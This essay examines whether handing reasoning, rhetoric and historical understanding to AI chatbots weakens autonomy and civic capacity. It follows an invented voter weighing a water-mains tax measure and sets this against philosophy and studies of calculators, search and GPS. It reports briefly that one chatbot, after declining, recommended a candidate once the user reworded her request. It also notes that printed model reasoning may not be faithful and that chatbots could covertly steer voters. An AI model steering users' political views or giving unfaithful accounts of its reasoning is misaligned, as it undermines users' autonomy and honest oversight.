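# Using AI for reasoning, rhetoric and history: how to judge whether it harms autonomy and civic capacity

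## What it means to hand thinking to AI, and what is in dispute

People now hand AI systems work that schools and democracies have long expected them to do themselves, such as reasoning through a problem, making an argument and understanding the past. Critics say this habit weakens abilities that self-government depends on. Defenders reply that people have always relied on tools and on one another, and have benefited from it. The dispute is hard to settle in general because "using AI" covers several different acts, and one person may do all of them in an evening.

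Suppose a voter finds Measure C on her local ballot. To pay for replacing the town's ageing water mains, the measure would lift a property tax cap that voters imposed in 1994. The legal text is eleven pages long, and the two campaigns disagree about what the change would cost a household. She asks a chatbot to summarise the measure and how the cap came about, and to weigh the arguments on each side. Then she asks how she should vote, and finally asks for a letter to the local newspaper supporting that vote.

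The case is invented, but real voters do much the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked the chatbot Claude whom to vote for. Robert Siebelink, facing 61 candidates for governor of California, filled in his ballot with Claude's help in less than half an hour. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. These voters were mostly choosing among candidates. A ballot measure is a clearer example because it usually has no party label, and the voter has only a proposal and the reasons for and against it.

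### What the voter hands over

All her requests are examples of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce the mental work a task demands. The term implies no blame, and even a shopping list qualifies. *Is AI making us stupid?*, by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, lists satellite navigation and the internet as earlier examples. But she offloads something different with each request.

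With the summary, she doesn't have to recall anything, or do the searching and reading that would have put it in her memory. That work would also have given her some historical understanding, which means knowing what happened, weighing the sources for it, and seeing how it led to the present. If she had read the newspapers from 1994, she might have found that the cap followed a scandal over council spending, and she might then have seen the present campaign differently. Cash and colleagues report considerable evidence that people who can rely on an external record while they learn are less likely to recall the information later. She may know the measure well while the summary is on her screen but remember little of it at a public meeting a week later.

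Weighing the two sides is reasoning, which means working out what follows from the facts. Somebody has to notice that one campaign's figure for the average household leaves out tenants, or that a burst main costs money too. Summarizing also takes a little reasoning, because it requires choosing what to leave out, so recall and reasoning cannot be fully separated.

A recommendation calls for judgement, so two neighbours can agree on every fact and inference about Measure C and still vote on opposite sides, because one cares more about pensioners on fixed incomes and the other about the pipes. AI companies train their chatbots to avoid recommending how to vote. Claude at first gave Taylor no recommendation. She then asked for progressive groups' guides and for strategic options, and was advised to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Johnson's exchange with ChatGPT began with a notice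 that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. Under that arrangement the voter keeps the judgement and hands the reasoning to the chatbot, although Taylor got past it just by rewording her question.

Writing the letter is part of rhetoric, which also includes finding and ordering arguments to persuade an audience. How much of this she hands to the AI depends on what she has already done. If she has made up her mind and could list her reasons, the AI is helping with the wording. If she asks for the letter straight after the recommendation, the AI supplies the reasons too, and she signs an argument she has never made herself.

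People can also hand over more or less of the thinking in each request. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with a maths problem who might have the AI submit an answer, review the AI's answer, ask for an explanation along with it, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. The voter could likewise write the letter herself and ask which sentence is weakest.

### What she might lose

A skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of task, such as reading a town budget, spotting a bad inference or writing a letter that holds a stranger's interest. A basic cognitive ability is a general mental capacity that skills draw on, such as working memory (holding several figures in mind at once) or attention (staying focused through a long, dull document). Cash and colleagues separate the two because they respond differently to use. Skills improve with practice and erode without it, whereas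 basic abilities appear to resist change. People who train on memory tasks, for example, mostly get better at those tasks and at little else. Cash and colleagues leave open whether offloading thinking for decades, or in early childhood, might also affect basic abilities.

Deskilling means losing a skill through disuse, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) stress in *Brainrot* that it is gradual and a matter of degree, so we should expect a skill to fade partly over time, not vanish. Losing a skill and never acquiring it affect different people. Chris Johnson, a 58-year-old in Atlanta quoted in the Inquirer article, had voted in every Georgia election for forty years and used to study the local paper beforehand. This year he asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian, and felt "a bit lazy" afterwards. He can compare the new habit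 with his old one, which an eighteen-year-old who has only ever voted with a chatbot's help cannot do.

Deskilling is easy to confuse with misplaced trust. Chalkidis and Søgaard define over-confidence as trusting a system beyond what it can do, and over-reliance as delegating to it at the expense of one's own capabilities. The Measure C voter could trust her chatbot exactly as much as it deserves and still forget how to read a budget after using it for ten elections.

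Whether that would matter depends on two further ideas, autonomy and civic capacity. Autonomy means governing oneself by acting on reasons one understands, with real options and free from manipulation, though philosophers disagree about how much weight each part should carry. Civic capacity is the ability to take part in self-government by judging claims, making and answering arguments, and holding power to account. A person can have one without much of the other. Someone who knowingly follows her union's voting guide, and knows why she trusts the union, acts on a reason she understands, but she may have nothing to say to an opponent at a town meeting. A practised debater may argue well but have little autonomy if his facts came from a system that steered him.

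A chatbot can steer a person's views in a single evening without weakening their skills. Rafael Batista, a researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a voter's existing leaning. He also said that outsiders cannot easily tell what biases shape the answers, because companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

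### How widely people use AI for such work

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

As of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use reached 44% in the technology industry. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the most common uses are writing, research and problem-solving, which are close to what the Measure C voter asks for. These figures don't measure whether employees think less as a result. Frequent users say they spend less time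 searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026).

In a weighted national sample of 1,003 US college students surveyed in September, 61% said they use AI to explain difficult concepts (Dartmouth, 2026). Only 11% said they use it to find answers to problem sets, but 49% think their peers do, so the true rate is uncertain. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May, found that 70% use AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 63% get an answer from it in some form, 25% sometimes hand in that answer unchanged, and 77% also use it without taking a direct answer, for instance to check finished work.

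Using AI for election information is less common so far. In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people, 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections, according to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Looking up candidates' positions and checking facts were among the most common purposes.

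### The critics' argument, premise by premise

Critics put the worry in many ways, but most versions reduce to four premises.

1. People hand the skill itself to AI, and stop exercising it.
2. The skill then weakens, or never forms.
3. Autonomy or civic capacity needs that skill.
4. What people gain from using AI does not make up for the loss.

If all four premises are true of the same skill, using AI for that skill damages self-government, either the voter's own or her town's. Showing that people forget how to spell, for example, does not show that they lose the sound judgement democracy needs. The premises may well be true of weighing evidence and false of formatting a letter, so a verdict on AI as a whole is seldom useful.

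None of the four mentions mistakes. Chatbots do get voting facts wrong, as McQue (2026) reported just before the midterms in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and relying on a false summary serves voters badly. But engineers can reduce errors, and the critics' argument would still apply to a chatbot that made none.

Many users would reject premise 1, that they hand over the skill. They ask for an explanation and then work the problem, or write a draft and then ask for corrections, and they would say they get more practice than before. A similar reply applies to people who never did the work. A voter who in other years would have left Measure C blank, or copied her party's recommendations, has no habit of weighing ballot measures to give up, so by using AI she has swapped one kind of offloading for another.

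The usual reply to premise 2, that the skill weakens, is that the effect depends on how people use AI. Cash and colleagues agree with the critics that complete offloading will almost certainly hinder learning, and they cite an experiment in which students who had let an AI tool solve their practice problems did worse once they lost access to it. They add that students whose AI tutor withheld the answers did no worse than those without AI. The durability of basic cognitive abilities is evidence only against the stronger claim that AI makes people generally less intelligent, since premise 2 concerns skills.

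The most philosophical reply is to premise 3. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" view, that a tool someone can reliably use becomes an external part of their thinking. On this view, asking what the voter can do without her chatbot is like testing a short-sighted person's vision without glasses. A more everyday version of the reply is based on the division of labour. Democracies have always relied on journalists, parties and experts who know things most citizens do not, and adults who have learned arithmetic lose little by using a calculator. The critic then has to name a core skill, meaning one whose loss would damage autonomy or civic capacity even if a machine did the task well. People dispute which skills qualify, and whether every citizen needs them or only enough citizens do.

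Those who reject premise 4 can accept the other premises. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, told the Inquirer's reporter that he had spent perhaps 20 hours researching his previous vote and one hour on this one, after checking some of the links. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, urges critics to ask "what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours in the county clerk's office. If a voter would otherwise rely on a leaflet or a guess, a summary may still be an improvement even if she forgets it by the weekend. Batista replies that a voter may leave such a conversation "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world", in which case she would report a gain whether or not she had made one.

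These replies suggest an order in which to judge a real case, in a classroom or at a polling place. The first step is to compare AI with earlier tools, because nearly every defence appeals to precedent. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, for example, Socrates relates the complaint that writing will weaken memory. If the four premises apply equally well to writing and the calculator, either the argument is unsound or the critic must explain what is different about AI.

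We next consider whether the skill is needed, before turning to measurements of its loss. This deliberately reverses the order of the premises. Most people can no longer shoe a horse, and nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous. A finding that students or voters have lost some ability means little until we have worked out what self-governing people and a democracy require, and therefore which skills people must keep.

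Testing for the loss is worthwhile only then, using an unaided test, which measures what people can do after the AI is taken away. Reasoning, writing and historical understanding need separate tests, since a person may keep one and lose another. Effects on voting and public debate come next, because there the gains that defenders claim can be compared with the losses. Safeguards come last, since the right one depends on what has gone wrong. If the voter has stopped weighing measures for herself, she might write down her own view before she opens the chatbot. If she never learned to weigh them, writing down her view first will help little, and she needs to be taught how.

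## Compare the case with writing, calculators and search engines

Defenders of AI often begin with Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BCE. In it, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who promises King Thamus that his invention, writing, will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people who trust in written marks will stop exercising their own memory, and that Theuth has found an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding" (in the Perseus Digital Library's translation). He expects people to read widely without a teacher and seem wise while staying mostly ignorant.

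The king's complaint follows the critics' four premises closely, and he was largely right about the loss of memory. Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, recalls bards who knew whole epics by heart and griots who could recite centuries of genealogy, and he accepts that writing made such feats unnecessary. But Thamus badly misjudged what people would gain. Writing made legal commentary, reliable history and science possible, because distant readers could check a claim and build on it. It helps the Measure C voter in the same way, because she can check her town's budget herself instead of relying on the treasurer's memory.

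Appiah finds that later tools also reduced individual skill while improving overall performance. Sailors stopped reading the stars in detail once they had sextants, satellite navigation then made the sextant unnecessary, and calculators replaced slide rules.

### Saving thought for what matters

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead turned this pattern into a general claim in 1911. Civilisation advances, he wrote, as people become able to perform more important operations without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, rebuilds the passage as a defence of AI in five steps, which he does not intend as a formally valid proof:

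1. Mental labour is hard and finite, so time spent on trivial matters leaves less for important ones.
2. It is good to have the time and ability to think more important thoughts.
3. So it would be good to spend less mental labour on trivial matters and more on important ones.
4. AI assistants reduce the mental labour that trivial matters take.
5. So it would be good to hand more mental operations to AI assistants.

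Some of the voter's requests fit this argument well. Calculating what a change in the tax cap would cost on a house like hers is routine, and if the chatbot does it, she has more time to consider whether the change is fair to pensioners. Danaher adds a point about people with little time or money. The behavioural researchers Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir found that people short of something vital focus so hard on the shortage that their other thinking suffers. An assistant that takes over some of the work might leave a voter with two jobs more attention for a ballot measure.

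But step 4 covers only trivial matters, while step 5 covers mental operations in general. Whitehead wanted people to save their thinking for decisive moments, and a vote is plausibly one of them, so his principle supports asking the chatbot for the sum but doesn't support asking it how to vote.

### When the tool counts as part of the thinker

A more radical defence is that the voter hands nothing over. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 in the head. Good players therefore rotate the shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the same process would count as thinking inside the skull, it also counts as thinking on the screen.

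Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, who is healthy, searches her memory. They hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it. On this view, taking away the notebook would be like removing part of his brain, and an unaided test would assess only part of the person.

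Clark has since applied the idea to AI. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, he says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with the knowledge in the biological part, and he expects this to become routine as people use more personalised AI.

The voter's chatbot is a harder case for extended cognition than Otto's notebook. Otto has already learned what is in his notebook, whereas the summary of Measure C contains things the voter never knew, so consulting it resembles asking a well-informed neighbour. Clark, in an earlier passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, also describes the organism as the core of the extended system and "currently the most active element". That description is difficult to apply when a voter types one line and receives six hundred words of argument.

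Even supporters of the extended mind can share the critics' concern. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, examine AI from that perspective and still warn that AI may replace students' own mental activity. According to a New Scientist article, Clark regards extension as neither good nor bad in itself, and he worries about power cuts and cyberattacks making the services unavailable. Clark and Chalmers also grant that the resources a brain carries everywhere are interesting in their own right. The view may be right about where the voter's thinking happens, but we still need to know whether she now judges ballot measures better or worse, and what she can do when her phone is off.

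### What effort leaves behind

In *The Glass Cage* (2014), as Danaher reports it, the writer Nicholas Carr objects that nobody has shown the last step of Whitehead's argument, that people will spend the saved effort on better thoughts. Relying on automation may weaken the faculties that better thoughts require, leaving people less able to think well at decisive moments. Danaher calls this the degeneration argument.

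Carr's evidence begins with the generation effect. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave 24 students a stack of 100 cards. Some students read aloud a complete pair of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter f, and had to come up with the synonym "fast" themselves. The students who produced the words recognised more of them afterwards and were more confident about their answers. A second experiment found the same result whether or not students knew they would be tested. In a third, the benefit on a recognition test was limited to the words students had produced and did not extend to the cue words printed beside them. According to Danaher, later research extended the effect to understanding and problem-solving. If it applies to chatbots, a voter may remember the question she composed better than the answer she read.

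Carr then reasons that if producing an answer strengthens memory and understanding, a tool that produces it for us should weaken them. He relies on experiments by Christof van Nimwegen's group in Utrecht, who built a computer puzzle about moving coloured balls between boxes. It was a disguised version of the riddle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. In the first experiment, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2004), in *Does context sensitivity in the interface help?*, gave 15 people a version that greyed out every illegal move. Another 15 could try any move and got an error message if it broke a rule. Neither group was reliably faster, but the people who had no moves greyed out scored 7.33 out of 8 on a test of the rules, against 6.40 for the others.

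Fourteen of the participants came back eight months later and solved the puzzle without prompts, in effect an unaided test. The group that had learned without prompts took 432 seconds on average to reach a first solution, compared with 778 for the other group. It also solved the original river riddle almost three times as often. The researchers call this a pilot study, and the results should be treated with caution. Each group had only seven people, and the difference in time was statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test and disappeared after the first solution.

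A follow-up with 32 students, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2005), in *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving*, again found that prompts made people neither faster nor more accurate, and that those without prompts knew the rules better. The experimenters also told half the students to plan carefully and the other half to hurry. Careful planning reduced wasted moves among students without prompts but made no difference to students who had them. That is awkward for anyone who hopes that users will keep their skills if a notice simply reminds them to think. (Danaher, describing a later paper from the group, reports that prompted players were quicker at first. Neither of these two experiments found that.)

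### Why the old false alarm doesn't settle the matter

Carr's experiments make the degeneration argument more credible than Thamus's bare prediction did, but a defender of AI can still reply that Thamus also predicted deskilling and writing turned out well. Danaher gives two reasons why this reply fails. First, it ignores the specific objections of today's critics, since AI need not change people's mental habits in the way that writing did. Second, we can dismiss Thamus because we know what people went on to do with writing, and we don't have that hindsight about AI.

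In an earlier essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher adds that past transitions went well because people found new and rewarding things to do with their minds. If machines became better than people at every mental task, there might be nothing comparable to move on to. The philosopher Lenz (2026) makes a similar point in *Cognitive offloading*, using food as an analogy. Sharing out the work of growing and preparing food was a great improvement for a long time, until people began harming themselves with fast food. Offloading can therefore succeed for a long time and still reach a point where it becomes harmful.

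Neither reason shows that the critics are right, only that we need to examine the particular case. Danaher is as demanding of Carr as of Carr's opponents. He grants that people who stop doing a task will probably get worse at it. He then gives the example of his own bank, which sorts his spending into categories and suggests savings. He no longer tries to track his money in his head, so he has presumably lost some ability, but he saves more each month and never enjoyed the task. To object to AI in general, Carr would have to show either that the loss spreads beyond the task or that the lost ability is so valuable that life would be much worse without it.

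Carr and others do argue that the harm spreads. They think the internet has already made people so distracted that AI will add to an existing weakness, and they cite Clifford Nass's research on people who work amid constant interruption and then struggle to focus when they need to. Danaher treats this as a serious reason for care. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to damage general mental capacities, because basic cognitive abilities such as attention appear to resist change, as Cash and colleagues report. The critic has a stronger case on the other condition, that the skill at risk is a core one.

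### Tools that teach and tools that replace

The complexity scientist David Krakauer offers a seemingly quicker way to tell good tools from bad. As Danaher explains in the IEET essay, Krakauer calls a tool complementary if people gain a skill from using it that they keep without it. Expert abacus users, for example, can calculate quickly without the frame by picturing the beads. A competitive tool, a category in which Krakauer includes calculators and AI, improves performance only while it is in use. Someone who multiplies 1,237 by 456 on a calculator is no better at multiplication afterward, and may be worse, since the calculator doesn't show how it reached the answer.

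Danaher finds the distinction useful but too crude, and would prefer a spectrum. He says Krakauer overlooks tools like the notepad, which improves Danaher's thinking without doing it for him, even though he can't replace it with a mental picture as an abacus user can. The essay also cites the novelist R. Scott Bakker, who notes that writing itself would count as competitive under Krakauer's distinction. Since writing is one of the most valuable inventions in history, calling a tool "competitive" doesn't tell us whether to avoid it.

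Krakauer's test is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which may be either kind of tool depending on the request. A voter who asks which argument in her draft letter is weakest, and then repairs it herself, may well write a better letter next time without help. If she asks for the finished letter, she is using the chatbot like a calculator. The test therefore works better on uses than on products. A teacher or parent can apply it to a particular use by asking what the user could do tomorrow without the tool.

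### The record of calculators, search engines and navigation

Calculators, Krakauer's example of a competitive tool, have a surprisingly good record. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 studies that compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who did not. In almost every school year, pupils who used them alongside traditional teaching were at least as good with pencil and paper, and average pupils were often better. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use appeared to hold back basic skills. Ellington (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*, combined 54 studies and found gains when pupils could also use calculators in the test. When they could not, results were mixed, but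 calculator use had not hindered their skills.

The teachers in these studies kept teaching arithmetic. The studies are therefore good evidence that pupils can use a tool alongside practice without harm, but they provide little evidence of what happens when the tool replaces practice. The fourth-grade results offer a hint of this, because many children are still learning written arithmetic at that age. A school that wants to cite the calculator as a precedent for AI would have to keep teaching the underlying skill, as the schools in these studies did.

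Research on search engines has tested memory more directly. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a fact better than the fact itself. People were also slower to name the colour of computer-related words after hard questions, which suggests that the questions had made them think of computers.

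Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015*, repeated 21 experiments with larger samples, and the colour-naming test was one of eight that failed to replicate. The finding about saving has held up better, though Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well only if they perceive the saving as reliable. The evidence therefore reasonably supports the claim that people put less into memory when they trust a record to keep it, but not the much broader popular claim that Google is ruining memory.

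Anyone who can alter a record can also mislead the people who rely on it. The New Scientist article describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers inserted a word into the typed list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there from the start.

Satellite navigation provides the clearest sign of a skill fading with disuse. In *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments where they had to find their own way. Drivers with more lifetime experience of GPS had worse spatial memory. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and those who had used GPS most since then had declined most. Heavy users had not rated their sense of direction lower at the start,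 which counts against the idea that poor navigators simply use GPS more. But the follow-up group was very small, and the study did not assign drivers to use GPS or go without it.

These studies fit Danaher's account better than Carr's. Pupils who kept practising arithmetic retained the skill, and drivers who stopped finding their own way seem to have lost some of that ability. None of the studies shows that losing one skill weakens thinking in general. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many skills a person stops practising at once.

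### What AI systems change

Earlier tools each took over a fairly specific task. Time (2026) lists as examples notebooks for memory, calculators for computation and maps for navigation, and notes that people can now also offload analysis, idea generation and decisions. The article quotes Evan Risko, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo who studies offloading: "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours."

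This breadth weakens the analogy. Whitehead's argument holds only if people can put the saved effort into other thinking, and narrow tools left them plenty to do. A pupil with a calculator still had to work out which numbers to multiply. The Measure C voter who has the chatbot summarise the legal text can spend her effort weighing the two sides, but she can also hand that over by typing one more sentence. Breadth also gives Carr a better argument than the one about general mental decline, since a person could lose many separate skills at once even if her attention and working memory stayed the same. But writing was also a broad invention, which changed law and science as well as memory, and nobody has to use everything a chatbot offers. The precedents are therefore still a fair guide for someone who uses AI for one routine job, but a poor one for someone who uses it at every stage of a task.

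Voters have always been able to borrow their reasons from an editorial or a party leaflet, and Schopenhauer, whom Lenz quotes, complained long ago that when we read, "someone else is thinking for us". But a voter can now get an argument that answers her own question and is ready to sign. To take a letter's reasoning from an editorial, she had to find the editorial, decide that she agreed with it and put it in her own words. This seems the most serious break with the past for the skills of reasoning and rhetoric. Van Nimwegen's puzzle software showed people only which moves were legal and left them to find the solution, yet they learned less. A chatbot can supply the whole solution. Moving coloured balls in a puzzle is very different from writing a letter about water mains, so the comparison gives us a reason to test for lost skill but cannot replace the test.

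The analogy also breaks down because an AI system can answer back, but this mostly helps the defender of AI use. Socrates complained that written words, like figures in a painting, look alive but stay silent when questioned. Appiah points out that language models do answer. A voter can ask a chatbot what a ballot measure would mean for tenants, or have it attack her reasons until she finds better ones, which is practice a leaflet can't give her. But a system that responds to her might also be able to steer her, which is a concern about autonomy more than skill.

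Socrates also described a better kind of word, written in the learner's mind and "able to defend itself". The voter's chatbot can defend her letter for as long as she asks it to, but she will have to defend it herself when a neighbour at the town meeting asks why tenants should pay for the pipes.

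## Ask whether the person still governs their own judgement

A voter who can't answer her neighbour's question may still have voted sensibly, and nobody made her vote as she did, but most accounts of autonomy require more than that. Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill both criticised people who borrow their judgement from others, and their criticisms apply even when the borrowed judgement is right.

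### Kant and Mill on borrowed judgement

Kant, in *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), defined enlightenment as people's release from a tutelage they have brought on themselves, the inability to use their own understanding without direction from someone else. His examples are a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me and a physician who decides my diet. He blamed laziness and cowardice, but also the guardians who tame the people in their care and then warn them how dangerous it is to walk alone. A few falls would teach them to walk, but nobody lets them try, so for the time being they really are incapable of using their own reason. Kant's account already contains the critics' second premise, that an unused skill weakens or never forms.

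Kant's remedy was the freedom to argue in writing before a reading public. One of his examples is a citizen who must pay a tax but may publish his objections to it, much like the voter writing her letter about Measure C. If a chatbot supplies her reasons, she has the freedom Kant wanted but isn't using it to reason. But Kant blames only people who could think the matter through and lack the resolution, so a voter who can't follow eleven pages of legal text is not to blame for her dependence.

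In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that making choices develops the person who makes them. He grants that other people's customs are evidence of what experience has taught them, and so deserve some deference. But their experience may be too narrow, or their conclusions may not suit this person's circumstances. Even a good and suitable custom gives someone no practice in judging if he follows it merely because it is the custom. Perception, judgement and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and Mill thought that, like muscles, they improve only with use.

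A better chatbot could draw on wide experience and fit its advice to the voter's house and income, but she would still lose practice in judging for herself. Mill imagines machines in human form that could build houses, try lawsuits and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them, because it matters "what manner of men they are that do it".

The evidence supports Mill's argument more for particular skills than for general faculties, since Cash and colleagues report that basic cognitive abilities seem to resist change. His argument is also a matter of degree, because people exercise their judgement only as much as they use it to decide what to do. Delegating one vote does little harm to a voter's judgement, while a lifelong habit of delegating might do a lot. She can consult a chatbot and still make a choice in Mill's sense if she treats its answer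 as evidence and then makes up her own mind.

### Reasons she understands

Kant and Mill explain why borrowed judgement might be bad for someone, but a teacher or official also has to recognise when it happens. Danaher uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for an autonomous choice. The chooser must understand the rationale for the choice, have an adequate range of valuable options, and be free from coercion and manipulation.

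Danaher, writing in 2018, doubts that AI does much damage to understanding. The complaint at the time was that nobody could reconstruct the logic of recommendation systems. He answers that someone who receives several recommendations still has to reflect on which to follow. Even someone who receives only one has some control over whether to defer to it, and can understand her own reasons for deferring. He sees a serious problem only when deference becomes completely automatic.

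Chatbots have since made it easier to get reasons. The voter can ask why the measure might cost a tenant money and get an answer she can follow. That answer may not describe how the system reached its recommendation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the step-by-step reasoning a model prints is not necessarily a faithful account of the computation behind it. But if a reason is sound and she understands it, she can act on it whatever produced it, just as she can accept a good argument from a campaigner whose motives she distrusts.

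A bigger difficulty is that people may not examine the answers they get. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments in which Shaw and Nave let 1,372 participants consult an AI assistant while answering questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Accurate advice improved participants' scores, and faulty advice lowered them below those of people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant raised their confidence, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and lets it override their own judgement. In ordinary offloading, the user hands over a task but can still evaluate the result. People may therefore defer to AI without scrutiny more easily than Danaher supposed, at least on short puzzles.

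### Options worth choosing between

Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough to eat and makes choices all day, but only about such things as whether to sleep now or a little later, so he isn't autonomous. Danaher thinks AI may help people's autonomy, because they now often face too many options and an assistant can narrow them down. He admits the evidence that too much choice paralyses people is mixed. Robert Siebelink, who had 61 candidates for governor to choose from, benefited from some filtering.

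The chatbot filters the considerations the Measure C voter sees, even though her options are fixed at voting yes, voting no or leaving the question blank. If its summary presents the measure as a choice between sound pipes and low taxes, it may never occur to her that the council could have charged heavy water users instead, or that she could press for that. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that much work on AI ethics assumes a decision has already taken shape, whereas many consequential decisions arise earlier. This matters especially for young people. A sixteen-year-old who asks a chatbot which of two subjects to drop may need someone to ask why she wants to drop either.

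### Freedom from steering

Danaher worries most about the independence condition. He expects few outright threats and thinks people would notice them, for example if a health app threatened them with higher insurance premiums for ignoring its advice. Nudging is harder to spot. It means arranging a choice so that people lean towards one option, as when a canteen puts healthy food at eye level. An AI system can keep rearranging the choice for each person based on their past behaviour, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging. Most of these systems also come from companies with their own commercial aims.

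Danaher then gives several reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Nobody's preferences are wholly of their own making, and for centuries the Church restricted ordinary Europeans' choices more than technology companies do now. Personalised systems often serve what users have already said they want. A few well-known companies are also easier to hold to account, and he is somewhat reassured by the scrutiny that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook to manipulate voters.

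The point about accountability seems weaker for chatbots. Somebody has to discover the steering first, and each voter gets her own answer in private, from a model whose training the company does not disclose. Danaher advises people to consider the source, and says that someone who has only a few options and finds the motives or power of the company behind the product abhorrent should probably avoid it. Whether the voter should use the chatbot for Measure C would therefore depend on what she thinks of the company. She could also ask a rival company's chatbot the same question and compare the answers, although agreement would not prove that both were neutral.

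### Endorsement, competence and authenticity

Other philosophers ask how a choice fits with what the person wants on reflection. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes he didn't, so when he takes it he acts against the will he would like to have. In 1988 Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

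On these views, the voter defers autonomously if she would approve of her deference after thinking about it. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore voter, seemed content with his single hour of research. Chris Johnson, the Georgia voter, felt lazy after asking ChatGPT, which suggests his new habit didn't match the kind of voter he wanted to be. The theories Danaher cites also require independence from manipulation, because whoever steers a person's desires may steer her reflections too.

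*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies a two-part account of autonomy to people who make decisions with AI support. Competence covers the abilities needed for practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that a person's motives and values are truly her own. The paper assesses both within a particular field, since a doctor might lose autonomy over diagnosis but keep it elsewhere.

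Buijsman and colleagues ask whether a person can tell when her tool is failing, which Raz's conditions leave out. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists know to pause a scan when a patient fails to hold their breath. AI systems mostly give no such warning, so users rely on general claims about accuracy and can't tell when to stop and check. A summary of Measure C that omits the clause on tenants reads as smoothly as a complete one. Buijsman and colleagues argue that the lack of warning reduces competence immediately, before any skill has faded, because people need to know when to doubt in order to know whether their decisions serve their own goals.

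They add that people may eventually lose the skill and confidence to overrule the system. But they don't regard every loss as a problem. A programmer who can no longer write some code alone may be no worse off if she produces better code with an assistant. They think losing control over one's decisions and values is much more serious. By that standard, the voter can safely stop calculating the tax on her own house, but she should be slower to stop judging whether the tax is fair.

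### When relying on others is rational

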